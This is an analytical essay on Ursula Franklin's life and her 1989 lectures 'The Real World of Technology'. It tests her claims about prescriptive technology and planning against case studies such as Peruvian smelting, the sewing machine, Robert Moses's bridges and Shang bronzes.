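# Ursula Franklin on Technology, Social Context and the Unforeseen Effects of Technical Plans

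## Ursula Franklin and her 1989 lectures

Ursula Franklin (1921–2016) was a German-born Canadian physicist and metallurgist. She is known outside the sciences mostly for six public lectures on technology and society that she gave in 1989 and published as *The Real World of Technology* (1990). In them she argued that a technology is a way of organising people, that it grows out of a particular society and then changes that society, and that plans which overlook this tend not to work as intended.

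Franklin grew up in Germany, the only child of an archaeologist and an art historian. Her mother was Jewish. The Nazis expelled Franklin from Berlin University, where she was studying chemistry and physics, and sent her parents to concentration camps and her to a forced labour camp. All three survived, according to Suurtamm's *Ursula Martius Franklin fonds* (2016), the University of Toronto archive's guide to her papers. Perovic, a Toronto colleague, adds in *Ursula Martius Franklin* (2017) that she worked outdoors repairing bombed buildings and that the cold permanently damaged her limbs. She spent 18 months in the camp, according to *Envirotech and Environmentalism* (2020), an article from CSTHA, Canada's association for the history of science and technology.

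Franklin received a doctorate in experimental physics in Berlin in 1948 and moved to Toronto on a fellowship the following year. She spent some fifteen years studying metals and alloys at the Ontario Research Foundation, joined the University of Toronto's metallurgy department in 1967, and in 1984 became the first woman to hold the title of University Professor there. She specialised in archaeometry, which applies modern materials analysis to ancient objects, and spent much of her career studying Chinese bronzes. By her account, she began to see technology as a matter of discipline and command when she worked out what kind of workforce the large castings must have needed.

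She was also a Quaker and a pacifist, which affected how the Canadian government treated her. The police kept a file on her from 1949 to 1984, and Suurtamm counts 577 pages in the copies that the national archives released. In 1985 a federal minister wrote to appoint her to the Atomic Energy Control Board, the country's nuclear regulator, but within days the Prime Minister's office announced that the letter had been an administrative error. Franklin mentions this in a note to the lectures, where she criticizes governments that watch their critics instead of talking to them.

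### Teeth, city plans and waste

Much of what Franklin later said about plans and the people who live under them seems to have come from her public work, beginning with the peace movement. She belonged to the Voice of Women, a Canadian group formed in 1960 out of alarm at the threat of nuclear war. The nuclear powers were then testing weapons in the open air, and the fallout contained strontium-90, a radioactive isotope that settles in growing bones and teeth because the body absorbs it much as it does calcium.

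From October 1962 to June 1963, Franklin led a study of how Canada monitored this fallout, determined to get the facts "straight and watertight". *The Voice of Women's Radiation Brief*, a history of the study published by the Network in Canadian History and Environment (NiCHE), reports that health officials in Saskatchewan told the volunteers they would save more lives by studying highway safety. The brief the volunteers gave the federal health minister included Franklin's calculation that a child in Sussex, New Brunswick, was receiving nearly 150 per cent more strontium-90 than a child in Ottawa.

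The tooth collection overlapped with this and outlasted it. NiCHE's *I Gave My Tooth to Science* (2020) recounts that women across Canada gathered more than 40,000 milk teeth between 1962 and 1965. With each tooth, the mother filled in a form on where she had lived while pregnant and whether she had fed the baby by breast or bottle. Because a dentist could have supplied the tooth but not this information, "one had to go to the mother and not the dentist", as Franklin recalled in an interview excerpted on rabble.ca.

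Accounts of what the Canadian tooth campaign achieved differ. Perovic writes that Franklin and her colleagues found large quantities of strontium-90 and that their work led to the 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere. That does not fit the results of Murray Hunt, the dental professor who worked with the group. He reported in March 1966, after the treaty, and in teeth formed in 1958 he found at most 3 picocuries of strontium-90 per gram of calcium, against a United Nations limit of 68. According to Suurtamm, Franklin believed that nobody ever analysed the teeth, which had gone to the nuclear laboratories at Chalk River. Hunt's and Franklin's accounts may both be partly right. NiCHE says that the women donated the teeth to Chalk River for *further* testing, so Hunt could have measured some of them and Chalk River none. If teeth did influence the treaty, they more likely came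 from a survey in St. Louis, Missouri, which started in 1958 and had more than 130,000 of them by 1963. The Canadian campaign probably mattered more as public pressure than as evidence.

Whatever its effect on the treaty, the episode resembles the cases Franklin later used. Governments planned the explosions but not the routes by which fallout reached children's bodies, and the people best placed to help trace it were mothers whom no planner had thought to ask.

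Franklin dealt with the same problem at a local scale during her years of involvement with the Toronto Planning Board. The city gave her an Award of Merit in 1982, mainly for her contribution to neighbourhood planning, according to the Ursula Franklin Academy, a Toronto high school named after her. In a paper for the board called *The Resource Base and the Habitat*, she pointed out that a large city has two conflicting functions. People live and bring up children there, while businesses exploit it as a source of customers and workers, much as a mining company exploits ore. The shopping centre's rubbish is then the equivalent of the mine's tailings, left for the community to clear up. One plan can hardly serve both functions equally, so it matters a good deal who draws it up.

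Franklin saw planning at the national level through the Science Council of Canada, a body of industrialists and academics that advised the federal government. She chaired the committee behind its 1977 report on a "conserver society", one that avoids waste and counts the full cost of what it makes. In *The Conserver Society*, a talk to a Toronto club the following spring, Franklin (1978) admitted that she had lost an argument in her own committee. She had wanted to define the conserver society as a process, a different method of making decisions, but her colleagues had wanted something they could publish. She explained her preference using the example of the pyramids. On one reading of the evidence, they were public works programmes that drew large numbers of people, many of them foreigners, into a common culture and its skills, and the labour mattered more than the monuments. She opened her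 1989 lectures with the same idea, that how people do something may matter more than what they produce.

### The lectures and their title

The Canadian Broadcasting Corporation (CBC) founded the Massey Lectures in 1961, in honour of the former Governor-General Vincent Massey, so that scholars could present original work to a general audience. Franklin gave hers as public talks, with long discussions afterwards, and CBC Radio broadcast them in November 1989. She probably gave six, since she mentions six public talks in a foreword she signed three months after the broadcasts, and the front matter of the 1990 book describes a six-part series. The Internet Archive has only five recordings, with a note that there may never have been more.

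In June 1999 House of Anansi Press published an expanded edition with four new chapters on privacy and intellectual property, the effect of newer technology on government, the shift from consumer to investment capitalism, and the Internet's effect on the craft of writing. The 1990 text already contains the whole argument about planning.

The book is a set of talks and reads like one. Franklin moves from Shang dynasty foundries to a Ben Wicks cartoon to the birth of her first child, and puts her references in notes at the end of each chapter. She calls her task "map-making", and says that she has often spoken of technology with foreboding but wants this time to contribute to clarity. The lectures therefore offer many cases but little systematic evidence.

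Franklin modelled her title, *The Real World of Technology*, on *The Real World of Democracy*, the political theorist C.B. Macpherson's 1965 Massey Lectures. She says she means to look at technology the way he looked at democracy, as ideas and dreams, practices and procedures, hopes and myths. Democracy includes not only ballot boxes but also the habits and beliefs that make people accept a count of votes, and it changes how people relate to one another. Franklin wants her listeners to think of technology in the same way, and to ask the questions about power and accountability that they would ask of a government. She also chose the title for the word "real", by which she means the experience of ordinary people in everyday life.

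Franklin's central metaphor, introduced on the first page of the first lecture, is that "technology has built the house in which we all live". People keep extending and remodelling this house, and hardly any human activity now takes place outside it. Its design affects everyone because the layout of the rooms and doors determines who can go where. She wants to know the house thoroughly, including its secret passages and trapdoors.

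The image of the house is useful because walls direct people's movement without anyone giving an order, and most people stop noticing them. Because the building never finishes, people can also move the walls. Taken literally, though, Franklin's sentence makes technology the builder, an independent force that constructs the house people live in. She denies this in the third lecture, where she warns against reading her as a technological determinist. The house makes better sense as something that people have built by technological means, for purposes that not all of them shared.

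### The argument in five steps

Franklin never numbers her steps, and she circles back over them from one lecture to the next. Put in order, they run like this.

1. **Technology is practice.** Franklin borrows from the economist Kenneth Boulding the idea that technology means ways of doing something, so that there is a technology of prayer as well as of ploughing. Machines belong to it, and so do procedures, organisation, special words and above all a mindset.
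2. **It comes from a society and changes it.** People develop a technology within existing social, economic and political arrangements. It may then reinforce those arrangements or destroy them, often in ways that nobody foresaw.
3. **Most of it now divides and prescribes work.** Franklin calls a technology prescriptive when it splits a job into steps for different people and leaves control with whoever arranges the steps. Those who work this way for long enough come to find it normal to follow instructions from outside.
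4. **Planning grew out of that.** Someone has to arrange the steps beforehand. Modern planning therefore has planners on one side and, on the other, the people who must conform, for whom Franklin coins the word "plannees".
5. **Plans go wrong because people and nature respond.** Plannees dodge, resist and make plans of their own, and nature goes its own way too. The planner, having assumed that everything outside the plan would hold still, has left no room for any of this.

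A reader could accept the first two steps, which many historians of technology would find uncontroversial, and still attribute most failed plans to bad data, bad luck or lack of money. The argument depends most on the fifth step. Franklin states it with varying force, and the cautious version is easier to defend. In one place she says that neglect of the plannees is "often" the reason a plan fails. A few pages later she says that a misreading of the surroundings is "largely" to blame for a set of failed forecasts, and by the end of the same lecture she has dropped the qualifier.

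### What Franklin means by context

The fifth step depends on the word "context", which she uses in two ways. Early in the first lecture, she uses it to explain her method. She considers technology so entangled with everything else, as both means and end, that a general definition would not help much, so she prefers to examine particular settings "because context is what matters most". Context here means the setting in which one looks at a technology, that is, who uses it, under whose authority, and for what.

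By the end of the fourth lecture, context has come to mean people and nature, and it is "not a passive medium but a dynamic counterpart". Franklin compares this to electrical induction, in which a changing field induces a current, which may induce a counter-current. In the same way, a plan provokes a response, the response changes the situation, and the planner has to take the next step in circumstances that the first step helped to create. She contrasts this with science, which does best when researchers can truly isolate what they study from its surroundings. She says this is why science had its first triumphs in astronomy, where the planets do not change their orbits in response to the astronomer.

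Franklin's 1978 speech gives a clear example of the idea. A study in Edmonton monitored electricity use in two identical apartment buildings, one where tenants paid for electricity separately and one where the rent included it. Consumption differed by 40 per cent. An engineer's drawings would have shown no difference between the buildings, because the difference lay in the billing and in how tenants responded to it. Franklin does not name the study, and with only two buildings, one set of tenants may have been thriftier to begin with. Still, the direction of the result is unsurprising.

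Context in this sense is so broad that it could explain every failure without predicting any. After any failure, one can find some person or river that did not behave as the planner assumed. The claim is specific only when one can identify, before the plan goes ahead, who or what is likely to respond and in which direction.

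## How technologies arise from a society and change it

Franklin calls technology a practice, meaning a way of doing something that a group has formalised, so that people can teach it, repeat it and notice when somebody does it wrong. Kenneth Boulding's comparison of prayer with ploughing illustrates this, because prayer needs hardly any equipment but has set practices, which the sacred books of most religions describe quite precisely. Someone may listen to a piece of music as a heartfelt plea for deliverance, Franklin says, but nobody will count it as prayer, because that is not how one prays. She thinks teaching has been formalised too. It now takes place in a particular building under a person with a particular qualification, and what somebody learns by working alongside a friend earns no credit.

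A shared practice also separates insiders from outsiders. Franklin tells of a meeting on Chinese bronzes at the Freer Gallery of Art, where she was the only person from engineering and most of the others were art historians or museum people. They held their magnifying glasses to their eyes and lifted the fragments into view, while she set hers on the fragment and moved her head. "They took one look at my magnifying glass and I was out," she recalls, though they stayed polite. She explains engineering's resistance to women in the same way, arguing that when men have done a job long enough, people come to see being male as part of it.

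This definition is so broad that no evidence could show technology and culture to be separate. Franklin also defines culture as a set of socially accepted practices and values, and if technology and culture both consist of practices, they go together by definition. One learns something only by taking a particular feature of a particular technology, such as the size of a furnace, and asking whether another society would have chosen differently.

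### The central statement

The second step of Franklin's argument rests on one sentence in the third lecture, where she says that technologies "arise out of a social structure" and are "grafted on to it". They may then strengthen that structure or break it up, and often nobody foresaw, or could have foreseen, which would happen.

The words "arise" and "grafted" are in some tension. A graft joins a cutting from one plant to another, so a grafted technology may have developed elsewhere, among people with other purposes. Franklin does not comment on this. A society can develop its own technologies or adopt them from elsewhere, and when it adopts one, it often takes over some of the arrangements that came with it.

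The claim that a technology may reinforce a society or destroy it rules out almost nothing. Franklin makes a stronger claim in the fifth lecture, where she says that "all things change when one thing changes" and gives the example of a dishwasher, which alters how a family talks and works together. Taken literally, this is too strong, since many gadgets are hardly used. But it is a reasonable warning to anyone who claims to be introducing one device for one task.

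Franklin also puts two very different kinds of effect into one clause, those that nobody foresaw and those that nobody could have foreseen, so each of her cases needs checking to see which it is. Some effects may have gone unforeseen because nobody asked the right people. Someone might well have predicted, for example, that radar traps would turn road safety into a contest of gadgets between drivers and police. Asking would not have helped with effects that nobody could have foreseen, and Franklin later writes of "domains of ignorance", things that people discover to be unknown only as a project proceeds.

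### Copper smelting in Peru

Franklin's main example of a technology that arose from a social arrangement is one she helped to work out. A colleague who had excavated a smelting site in Peru brought her some slag, the glassy waste that smelting leaves behind. She remembers saying, "This isn't slag, this is a dog's breakfast." The sample resembled none of the Roman, Chinese, European and Middle Eastern copper slags she had studied.

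Franklin explained the design of ancient Peruvian copper smelting by the way people paid their taxes. Most ordinary people owed the state or the local community a certain amount of labour, so whoever organised the smelting could count on many workers but not much skill. The organisers spread the work across a large number of furnaces no bigger than soup pots. Workers filled each one with ore and charcoal, heated it, let it cool, broke it up and separated the copper from the waste with water. Skilled artisans came in only at the end, to remelt and alloy the metal. Franklin says neither a Roman nor a modern engineer would have thought of this layout, but it suited the place.

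Franklin doesn't name the colleague or the site, but her description closely fits Batán Grande on Peru's north coast. *Batán Grande* (Shimada, Epstein and Craig, 1982) reported a smelting process there that had not previously been documented in the New World. The process produced slag with droplets of copper trapped in it rather than a clean pool of metal, so the smelters had to crush the slag to pick the droplets out.

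The excavators later tried the smelting themselves. Shimada and Craig (2013), in *The Style, Technology and Organization of Sicán Mining and Metallurgy, Northern Peru*, report that three or four people had to blow through tubes into a small furnace for about three hours without a break. They used about a kilogram of ground ore and flux (a mineral added to help the slag form) and some six kilograms of charcoal, and recovered roughly 30 grams of copper. That is nine to twelve hours of work, not counting the crushing. One rich tomb in the area contained 489 cast tools of copper-arsenic alloy weighing nearly 200 kilograms, which would have taken more than 6,000 smelts at that rate. The ancient crews were probably more skilled at smelting than the archaeologists, but whoever ran this industry clearly had plenty of labour available, much as Franklin supposed. Shimada and Craig also think that conscripts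 without special training could have done the mining once somebody had found the ore.

The dates fit her account less well. She cites studies of the Inca state for the labour tax, but the Inca reached this region only around 1460 to 1470. The Chimú, an empire from further south, had conquered it around 1375. Before them it belonged to the Sicán, a local kingdom, and the excavators, writing in Archaeology Magazine (1983), describe Sicán furnaces of about 850 to 1100 with the same shape and arrangement as the later ones. They count at least 500 years of continuity and say that the Chimú and Inca lords respected the local tradition, so the empires took over an existing process.

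An earlier Sicán labour tax might still have produced it. But Shimada and Craig find that before the Chimú arrived, each workshop had a good deal of independence in its daily work and its own row of furnaces, grinding stones, charcoal pit and decorated clay nozzles. The 1983 article estimates that even under the Chimú, each workshop had six to eight workers, who probably lived on site and did both the smelting and the crushing. That sounds more like a resident crew than farmers drafted for labour.

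The smelting also took more skill than Franklin thought. She says experts did the alloying at the end, but Shimada and Craig conclude that the smelters made the alloy in the furnace, by adding ores that contained arsenic to the copper ore. Somebody had to choose and mix the ores. Perhaps one person in each crew knew how to do this, and the rest mostly blew air into the furnace.

Physical limits also kept the furnaces the size of soup pots. The smelters had no bellows, according to Archaeology Magazine, and relied on their lungs to reach and hold the temperature, but human breath can heat only so much charcoal. Charcoal was scarce on the dry coast, and beetle holes in surviving pieces suggest that people burned dying and fallen wood instead of felling healthy trees.

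The labour tax is probably a better explanation of why the method lasted than of how it began. A state that can summon workers has little reason to look for a process that needs fewer of them. Shimada and Craig say that both empires recognised the value of the Sicán metallurgy and intensified it. The smelters are therefore a fairly good example of a technology that rulers fitted into a new social structure, but it is doubtful that the technology arose from that structure.

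A comparison that Franklin takes from Thomas Hughes's history of early electricity supply, *Networks of Power* (1983), is stronger evidence that technologies arise from a society. London had powerful local governments and got many small, scattered generating stations. Berlin, in a country whose politics were centralising, got one centralised system for the whole city. The technology was much the same in both cities but the politics differed, a contrast that the Peruvian slag cannot offer.

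### The stages of adoption

To explain her claim that technologies also change a society, Franklin starts with the sequence of invention, growth, acceptance, standardisation and stagnation that historians of technology often describe. She retells it from the point of view of the people who adopt the technology.

At first, users are excited by a new technology and free to choose whether to use it. Young men polished and tuned their first cars with such devotion that the media theorist Marshall McLuhan called the car a "mechanical bride". People built their own record players from kits and compared the results. Then manufacturers standardise the product, and owners can do little to it beyond swapping parts. The alternatives also decline. As railways gave way to roads, the car changed from a pleasure to a necessity for many people. Franklin calls users at this stage "captive supporters" of the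 technology and of everything that keeps it running.

Franklin's best example is the telephone. In its early decades the operators, most of whom were women, did more than connect calls. They took messages, arranged conference calls and, on the night of the 1892 presidential election, gave subscribers hourly results. In Paris, people could listen to half an hour of opera by telephone for five centimes. Franklin describes the operators as the people who found out what the telephone was good for. Once the telephone had become a normal part of life, the companies automated the switchboards, and most of the shared uses disappeared along with the operators.

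In 1989 Franklin thought the home computer was still in its honeymoon. The cheerful tips in computer magazines reminded her of the women's magazines that had once promoted packaged cake mix, and she expected the friendliness to give way to control. Her forecast has held up fairly well for phones and tablets, which most owners can't open or alter, but less well for software, since volunteers still write a great deal of it and give it away.

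Franklin says that the pattern does not depend on a device's technical features, but she supports this only with technologies that fit the pattern. The bicycle is older than the car and its makers standardised it long ago, yet a person can still mend one in the kitchen or leave it at home. It never needed an expensive network of its own, and it did not drive out the alternatives. This suggests that a device's features do matter, because they affect how much supporting structure it requires.

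### The sewing machine

Franklin's fullest example is the sewing machine, which went on sale in 1851 as a household appliance that would free women from the drudgery of sewing by hand. She quotes an 1860 prediction, taken from an article by Cheris Kramarae, that the machine would "effectively banish ragged and unclad humanity from every class" and allow charities to do a hundred times as much to clothe the poor as all the willing ladies in the civilised world.

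Franklin describes how employers then put sewing machines into sweatshops and hired women, many of them immigrants, to run them. One worker sewed up sleeves, another set them in, another made buttonholes and another pressed the shirt. Cheap ready-made clothes filled the shops, and people used their machines at home less. Franklin concludes that "the structures and infrastructures" that people put in place to spread the machine's use and make others depend on it, rather than the device itself, turned the promised liberation into enslavement.

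Predictions made in 1860 were mainly about clothes, and they were not far wrong. Franklin herself says that machine-sewn garments became readily available. The mistake she identifies was to assume that the people who had always sewn would go on sewing in the same setting, only faster.

The sewing machine was certainly faster than hand sewing. The manufacturer Wheeler & Wilson published time trials in the early 1860s in which a man's shirt took 14 hours and 26 minutes by hand and 1 hour and 16 minutes by machine. The company had good reason to choose flattering conditions, but even half that gain would have greatly reduced the labour in a shirt, and presumably its price. It is less clear whether women at home got the saved hours back. The historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan argued in *More Work for Mother* (1983) that household appliances in general did not give housewives much more leisure, partly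 because standards rose and partly because other people stopped helping. Her account agrees with Franklin's, although the effect she describes did not depend on sweatshops.

Franklin's account is weaker on the period before the sewing machine. Thomas Hood published "The Song of the Shirt", his poem about a poor seamstress, in 1843, when she would have been sewing by hand. Sewing for wages was already notorious for the misery of its workers. This supports Franklin's claim that the machine was not to blame, but it weakens her story of a promise that turned into enslavement, because many of the women in the sweatshops were not free to begin with.

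The decline of home sewing also came later than Franklin implies. Ebenezer Butterick began selling paper dress patterns in graded sizes in 1863, and many women with sewing machines at home bought them. Men's clothing moved into factories well before women's dresses did. A housewife making a dress and a pieceworker finishing trousers therefore used the same machine, often in similar rooms, but ended up in very different positions. The machine can hardly explain this difference, which came from who owned the cloth, who set the rate and who sold the result. Franklin seems to be right about this.

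Franklin goes too far, though, if she means that the sewing machine was irrelevant to sweatshops. The machine did not require them, but it made them easy to set up. It was small, fairly cheap and driven by the foot, so a contractor could open a sweatshop in a rented room with very little money, which nobody could have done with a steam-powered loom.

By the usual account, the French tailor Barthélemy Thimonnier had some eighty machines stitching army uniforms in a Paris workshop in 1831 when a crowd of other tailors broke in and wrecked them. The tailors understood well enough what a room full of sewing machines would do to their trade, twenty years before the household version and nearly thirty before the prediction about ragged humanity. They foresaw the threat to men's jobs but little of what would happen to immigrant women in New York. Still, the effects look foreseeable, and the promoters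 seem not to have cared to ask about them.

### Is this technological determinism?

Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by its own logic and society has to adapt to the results. Readers have found something like it in Franklin from the beginning. Willard McCarty, who recommended her book to an e-mail list of humanities scholars in July 1990, took her to argue that "we tend to be ruled by our own creations". Within a week, he reported, several members had in effect objected that she was telling an old kind of story, in which something good becomes corrupt and people can recover it only by making sacrifices to go back.

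In her third lecture, Franklin says that nothing in her survey should suggest a belief in "the autonomy of technology per se". She adds that in a world this complex, neither the view that everything is possible nor the view that everything is preordained can be right.

Jacques Ellul, the French critic of technology, is the obvious person to compare with Franklin, who cites his *The Technological System* a page later. In *The Technological Society*, Ellul defined what he called technique as "the totality of methods rationally arrived at and having absolute efficiency" in every field of human activity, so for him, as for Franklin, machines are only a part of it. But Ellul thought technique had become autonomous. In his view, once people accept efficiency as the test, the choice of the most efficient method is more or less automatic, and the person who appears to decide only identifies that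 method.

Franklin accepts Ellul's account of how tightly technologies are connected. When computers enter one sector, she says, practice changes in all of them. But she prefers "a web of interactions" to his word, "system." Pulling one thread of a web also disturbs the rest, but people weave webs. Anyone who has woven or knitted, she says, knows that one can change a pattern, though only at particular points and only in ways that do not destroy the fabric.

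That is a good image, but Franklin does not say there how to find those points. Her stages of adoption suggest that they come early, while people can still choose whether to use a technology, but that is also when people know least about what it will do. David Collingridge described this dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), which Franklin cites in her notes. While a technology is easy to change, nobody can see why it should change, and by the time the reasons are clear, change has become slow and expensive.

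The other side of the comparison is the social-shaping school, which takes its name from *The Social Shaping of Technology* (1985), a collection edited by Donald MacKenzie and Judy Wajcman. Its contributors explained the form technologies take by money, politics and habit as well as engineering. Cowan's chapter on the refrigerator is the best known. Gas refrigerators ran silently and had few moving parts, but the humming electric kind prevailed because General Electric and its rivals had more money to develop and advertise it, and benefited when households used more electricity. Franklin cites the collection in the note to her central statement, where she says that technologies develop within a social, economic and political context.

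Her statement begins near MacKenzie and Wajcman and ends closer to Ellul. The two halves are consistent if society shapes a technology while it is young, and the technology shapes society once roads, standards and jobs have grown up around it. Her language sometimes goes further than this. In the last lecture she says prescriptive technologies have "taken over like a giant occupation force", which leaves people little room to change them. A few pages on, however, she rejects the idea that entrenched systems cannot change, and points to the abolition of slavery and child labour. In her view, people found other ways to get the work done only after they had come to find these practices intolerable. Historians dispute that order of events, but a determinist would be unlikely to propose it.

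### Robert Moses's bridges

Franklin's example of a design that reinforced a social order is the parkways of New York State, where Robert Moses controlled much of the public works for decades. Drawing on Robert Caro's biography *The Power Broker* (1974), she says that Moses deliberately specified bridges so low that only private cars could pass beneath them. People who travelled by bus, because they were poor or black or both, could not reach the parks. Even then, she says, no official could have announced such a policy, but a technical specification could achieve it unannounced. By the time the public understood, in her account, the bridges had been built and it was too late.

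Many others had used the story before her. The political theorist Langdon Winner made it famous in his 1980 essay *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, which MacKenzie and Wajcman reprinted in their collection. Latour (2022), in an article republished by the design magazine *Domus*, calls it one of Winner's favourite examples. The German sociologist Bernward Joerges looked into the story in *Do Politics Have Artefacts?* (1999) and found that it changed as scholars passed it on, until in one version Winner himself had noticed the low bridges and investigated them.

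Joerges points out that Caro's evidence about the bridges consists of two interviews. Sidney Shapiro, an engineer who had worked for Moses, told Caro that decades earlier Moses had instructed him to build the bridges too low for buses. Lee Koppelman, a regional planner, inferred a motive from the bridges' height. He remembered noticing a low bridge, buying a yardstick and measuring the next one at eleven feet at the kerb, where he would have expected fourteen.

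Joerges adds two objections that would hold even if Shapiro remembered correctly. First, parkways all over the United States excluded buses and lorries by law, because their designers meant them as long parks to drive through, so low bridges were not needed to keep buses out. He knows of one exception, the road from Washington to Mount Vernon. Second, people could reach the sea without the parkways, since Long Island already had a railway and a fairly dense network of ordinary roads when Moses began building in 1924. Black New Yorkers could reach the beaches by many routes, yet Jones Beach, the one Moses cared about most, stayed white. Moses himself blamed the 80-cent fare in 1951 for keeping low-income families away.

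Joerges calls Moses an "undemocratic scoundrel" and does not try to clear him. Woolgar and Cooper (1999) replied to Joerges in the same issue of the journal with *Do artefacts have ambivalence?*, and in their subtitle they count the bridges among the field's "urban legends". Joerges then answered them in *Scams Cannot be Busted*.

The most useful later evidence came from Thomas Campanella, a historian of city planning at Cornell. In the article excerpted in Bunk's *The True Measure of Robert Moses (and His Racist Bridges)*, he says he had long doubted the story, though not Moses's bigotry. He agreed with Joerges that the ban on buses was normal and had nothing to do with race. He then compared the heights of the 20 original bridges and overpasses on Moses's Southern State Parkway with those of 20 on other parkways of the time. Moses's were substantially lower, according to a newspaper fact-check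 summarised in Planetizen's *Robert Moses, Robert Caro Back in the News*. NYC Urbanism's *Robert Moses' Low Parkway Bridges* gives an average clearance of 107.6 inches on the eastbound side, just under nine feet, with four bridges below eight feet.

This removes one innocent explanation, that Moses only built what everyone else built. It does not prove his motive or answer Joerges's point about other routes. On balance, Moses may well have given the order Shapiro remembered, perhaps to stop a later administration from letting buses in. The bridges are much less likely to have kept people off the beach, since other measures would have done more. Moses vetoed a branch of the railway to Jones Beach. According to Mobilities Journal's *Robert Moses' Southern State Parkway*, a student project, buses also needed permits to enter the state parks, and groups of black visitors found these very hard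 to get.

If the story about Moses's low bridges is false, Franklin loses her clearest case of a political decision hidden in a technical one. She told it because a bridge nine feet high keeps buses out without a public rule that citizens can read and contest. She also gives the example of nuclear reactors, which escaped public debate because Canadians never voted on whether to pay for them, but nobody disguised the reactors as anything else. Her later remark about the "technological packaging" of racial and class bias rests directly on the Moses story and would need a new illustration.

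This weakens Franklin's central statement very little. By her own definition, a rule about buses, a permit system and a cancelled railway line are all technology, just as concrete is, and they served the same end. Joerges comes close to this view when he argues that the power of a built thing lies in who has the right to use it and hardly ever in its shape. Franklin takes the same view of the sewing machine, blaming the surrounding structures rather than the device, but in the case of the bridges she blames the device.

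The bridge story was an odd one for her to choose in a book about why plans so often fail. If it is true as she tells it, a planner foresaw exactly what his design would do, and it worked as he intended for decades while the people it affected found no way round it.

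## Prescriptive work and the production model

Franklin sorts technologies more by how people divide the work than by what they make or which tools they use. She calls a technology holistic when the person doing the job controls it from start to finish. A potter decides how thick the wall should be while the pot is still on the wheel, and a cook decides when the roast is done. In prescriptive work, someone else arranges the steps, and each worker needs to know how to do only one.

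Craftspeople specialise too, but by product. Franklin quotes the anthropologist Melville Herskovits on societies where one woman makes pots for everyday use and another only for religious rites. Herskovits hardly ever found one woman gathering the clay, a second shaping it and a third firing it. That would be specialisation by process, which is Franklin's test for prescriptive work. People can also cooperate in holistic work, as long as each stays in charge of making something.

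She also distinguishes technologies that make work easier from those that increase control over it. A word processor on its own spares the typist some effort, as the electric typewriter did before it. Once an office links its word processors into a system, the manager can time the typists, split up their assignments and monitor how they interact. Franklin thought most modern changes were of this controlling kind.

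Franklin acknowledges the benefits of dividing work. She quotes Sir William Petty, who wrote in the 1680s that a watch would be better and cheaper if one man made the wheels, another the spring, another the dial and another the case. She also notes that Roman potteries made red tableware to very close tolerances long before there were factories.

### Casting a bronze cauldron

Franklin's fullest example comes from China around 1200 BC, under the Shang dynasty, when foundries cast large ritual vessels for the king and the nobility. They made a three-legged cauldron as follows.

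1. A model-maker built a full-size model of the vessel, usually in clay, complete with all its decoration.
2. Potters coated the model with very fine clay and then with coarser clay, and let the coating dry.
3. They cut the coating into segments, lifted these off like orange peel and fired them so that they would keep their shape. Archaeologists call the result a piece mould.
4. They put the segments back together around a core, leaving a gap for the metal, a way to pour it in and a way for the air to get out, and set the whole assembly in a pit.
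5. Metalworkers melted copper, tin and lead together in the right proportions and filled the gap. The lead helped the metal take up fine ornament.

Towards the end of the dynasty, the foundries were casting cauldrons of 800 kilograms and more. Franklin concluded from X-rays and other technical studies that they made each cauldron in essentially one pour. The crews therefore had to handle about 1,000 kilograms of liquid bronze at more than 1,000°C, in many crucibles that all had to be ready at about the same time.

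Hardly anyone in this sequence could make decisions as the work went along. The model-maker had to know every later step, because the shape of the model determined whether the mould would come away cleanly. The potters had to make the gap the right size, since nobody could adjust it after the metal was poured. Whoever prepared the alloy had to know how much metal the gap would hold.

The size of the vessels probably accounts for much of this strictness, since a small cup made by the same method would hardly have needed a commander. A Shang crew that bungled the pour had to break up the casting and start over with a new mould, while a Peruvian crew that spoiled a smelt lost about thirty grams of copper and could try again.

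Some of Franklin's technical details are wrong or too simple. She says that the potters had to fire the moulds at temperatures above the melting point of bronze. SciPod's *Bronze Casting Moulds Reveal Late Shang Dynasty Craftsmanship*, an article on Wen Yin Cheng's research, gives only 850 to 950°C for moulds from Anyang, the last Shang capital. The potters there used quartz-rich silt, which withstands heat well. Chinese casters also did not always use a single pour. For complicated shapes, according to *Decorated Models Replication and Assembly Lines for Bronze Industrial Production*, they might cast some parts first and join them to the rest in later pours. Neither correction makes the work less divided, since SciPod reports signs of a division of labour even among the mould makers, and extra pours add steps.

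More importantly, the Shang foundries did not mass-produce anything. Franklin says that prescriptive technologies yield products in numbers and qualities set beforehand. But according to a Times Higher Education article on the bronzes, until about the sixth century BC a caster who wanted two matching vessels carved two matching models, although he could have taken several moulds from one. Each Shang vessel was therefore one of a kind, which is how Franklin describes the products of craft. The model-maker seems to have worked much as an artisan does, while the potters and metalworkers who came after him had little choice. Franklin's two categories fit individual jobs better than whole technologies.

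### The culture of compliance

Franklin compares prescriptive work to an orchestra, whose players need skill but must also follow the score. In political terms, she says, prescriptive technologies are "designs for compliance".

Franklin argues that people who have grown used to following instructions at work accept the same treatment from governments, offices and social services, and eventually find it hard to imagine any other way of doing things. She calls this a "social mortgage" on the benefits of prescriptive work.

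One of Franklin's modern examples is the "smart" building, where a worker's card opens only the doors the job requires, and the system can record where the worker has been. She jokes that the designer of such a building would have arranged for Adam and Eve never to see apples. She argues that people lose occasions for judgement, especially principled judgement, when a designer has settled the goal in advance.

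Franklin offers little evidence that habits learned at work spread to the rest of life, but some exists. The sociologists Melvin Kohn and Carmi Schooler interviewed about 3,100 American working men in 1964 and interviewed about 700 of them again ten years later. In *Work and Personality* (1983), they report that routine, closely supervised jobs made men less flexible in their thinking and more inclined to conform, while jobs that called for independent judgement had the opposite effect. The men's personalities also affected which jobs they ended up in, but the jobs still influenced their personalities.

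This supports Franklin's claim about individuals. It is harder to say whether the effect produces a culture of compliance. By most accounts, people in rich countries have become less deferential to authority since the 1960s, even though Franklin says prescriptive methods were spreading into administration and much else during that period.

### Bronze and bureaucracy

Franklin argues that early experience of prescriptive work helped shape Chinese political thought and behaviour, including the all-embracing bureaucracy, the imperial examinations and the stress on *li*, the right way of doing something.

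The historian David Keightley drew on Franklin's work on casting but put the causes in a different order. Keightley (1990), in *Early Civilization in China*, cites one of her papers when he says that the Shang bronze industry depended on the ability to mobilise labour on a large scale. On his account, the rulers could already command workers, and the foundries made use of this. He likewise thinks the great waterworks of the later empire grew out of existing habits of organisation rather than creating them.

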